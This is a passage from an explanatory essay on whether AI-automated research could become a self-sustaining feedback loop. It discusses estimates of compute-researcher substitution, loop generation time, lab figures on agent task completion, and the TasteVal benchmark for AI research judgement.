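If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can never double the effort. Growth could then explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because it would allow human researchers to cause an explosion without AI.

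Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories use 2% more computing per researcher when its relative price falls by 1%, σ is 2. Their estimate was 2.58, so computing and researchers appeared to replace each other easily.

They then repeated the analysis, this time measuring computing by how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, because a test on a small model may not show what will work on a large one. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

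The two estimates differ because one measures the price of computing per operation and the other per frontier-sized experiment. Each operation became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, the laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If the price is measured per operation, they spent more on computing as it got cheaper, which suggests that they were using it in place of people. The price per experiment rose, so by that measure the same spending suggests that they couldn't do without it.

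The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate uses better data. But if total computing were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. Which version is right therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

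### The time for one turn of the loop

The growth equation also assumes that every improvement immediately contributes to further improvement. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test the next system before it can contribute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time and shows that it limits how explosive growth can become.

Take the example in which infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. If each doubling needs one turn of the loop, and every turn takes at least three months, the doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. From then on, efficiency rises 16-fold a year, but the growth rate no longer increases. If each turn brought a larger gain than the last, the growth rate would keep rising, but efficiency still couldn't become infinite by any particular date, because only a finite number of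 turns fit before it.

The loops in AI development run at different speeds. An agent can rewrite its harness in seconds, a better way of training large models takes months to develop, and new machines for making chips can take decades. A fast loop usually changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so it tends to run out of improvements if everything else stays the same. The experiments with harnesses around fixed models fit that pattern.

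Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about delay. In his model, the effect of a small improvement can grow by a factor of at most k each turn. If k is 1.5 and a turn takes six months, the effect needs at least ten months to double, however many researchers and computers the laboratory adds.

Change could still be very rapid within these limits. If AI made research ten times as fast without any further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year. We also can't tell how far the process will go from a measurement of k at one moment, because k can change later, for example when someone finds a better method.

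### How much of the work AI does

Measurements of AI research can describe how much work AI does, how fast AI is progressing, or how quickly its ability to improve AI is growing. Most figures that companies publish are of the first kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March.

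*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. The overall success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks researchers delegate. It would rise if they learned to delegate only the tasks that agents do well, and fall if they began delegating harder ones.

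Doubling the success rate would also much less than double the speed of research. Suppose that such tasks take up 30% of researchers' time and that AI instantly completes the tasks it succeeds at. By Amdahl's law, a 23% success rate would make research 7% faster, and a 46% success rate would make it 16% faster. The remaining tasks may be harder to automate, and somebody has to check the results.

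eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The increase went along with greater use of the company's coding agent, Codex, but the supply of computing had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed someone to step in at least once.

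Individual discoveries are also measures of work done. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is a real contribution, for example, but it doesn't show how much AI contributes overall. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, points out that reports of such discoveries favour successes and are hard to compare with the human effort involved.

### How fast AI is progressing

Overall AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the index since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering. The change seems to have come with the first reasoning models, so a new method explains it better than a feedback loop does. Epoch AI also cautions that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

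Since then the index has risen in a straight line, while AI has taken on more of the research. Strong feedback should eventually bend the line upwards, so this is some evidence that the feedback has been weak so far. But the shape of the line depends on the scale. When a chess program's Elo rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A steady rise in the ECI could likewise correspond to accelerating growth on another reasonable scale.

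Software efficiency has also risen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure doesn't show whether people or AI found the improvements. Laboratories often use much of their computing power for experiments, which fits the worry that experiments could become the bottleneck.

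The speed of progress alone is a poor guide to k. A laboratory that hires more people and buys more computers will progress faster even if its k stays at 0.6. Burtsev also shows that a loop whose k has just passed 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time, because the extra gains are small at first.

### Choosing experiments

Choosing experiments better would ease a shortage of computing, since a researcher who needs half as many experiments gets twice as much from the same machines. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested described each experiment and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming in every run. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

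Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert took 20 hours to reach a score and a model took 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123.

The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. Newer models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, while the best result they can reach has improved more slowly.

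The tasks were also easier to measure than most research, because each came with a quick, reliable score that closely matched the final test. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall was not statistically significant. The models also handled noise less well than the experts. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the best human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

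### Inventing new methods

Choosing good experiments may not be enough if progress depends on new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the submissions with the published literature. Most of the better ones combined known techniques, a few changed a technique substantially, and none contained a newly invented component. None of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs contained one either. But the human experts also invented nothing, so 40 hours of computing on tasks like these may not require invention.

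Jaffe and Sherburn think progress on their tasks has come mainly from better tuning and from adapting known methods. The trend could slow if further gains depend on new ideas.

### From better researchers to a self-sustaining loop

Of these measurements, *TasteVal* comes closest to testing the recursive claim, because it tracks growth in the ability to improve AI. It resembles a swap test in that each model worked on the same tasks with the same computing budget and coding agent. Later models were better at improving AI, but people, using far more computing, played a large part in creating them. The results don't show how much earlier models contributed.

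In Jaffe and Sherburn's trend, the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, equivalent to about 15% more experimental computing per point. They calculated that if the trend also held for research at the leading laboratories, adding it to Cunningham and colleagues' model would make progress self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of returns to researcher quality. In the AI Futures Model, a separate forecasting model, the trend would raise from 51% to 88% the share of simulations in which better research judgement alone leads to ever-faster progress.

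The first of those results assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of the plausible range, and it doesn't sustain itself at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Both results assume that a trend from single-processor tasks with quick scoring applies to very large training runs. Jaffe and Sherburn call both results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

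A direct test would be a swap test inside a laboratory, in which two generations of AI each tried to build a successor with the same resources and human help. It would also have to show that the newer generation's advantage came from the older one's work. Weco's ignition test was inconclusive even on the much smaller scale of a research agent's harness.

Laboratories could narrow the range of estimates more easily by publishing figures they probably already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask each company to report how fast its algorithmic efficiency is growing, how it divides research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of its technical advances AI produces. The spending figures would replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research always uses a third as much computing as training.
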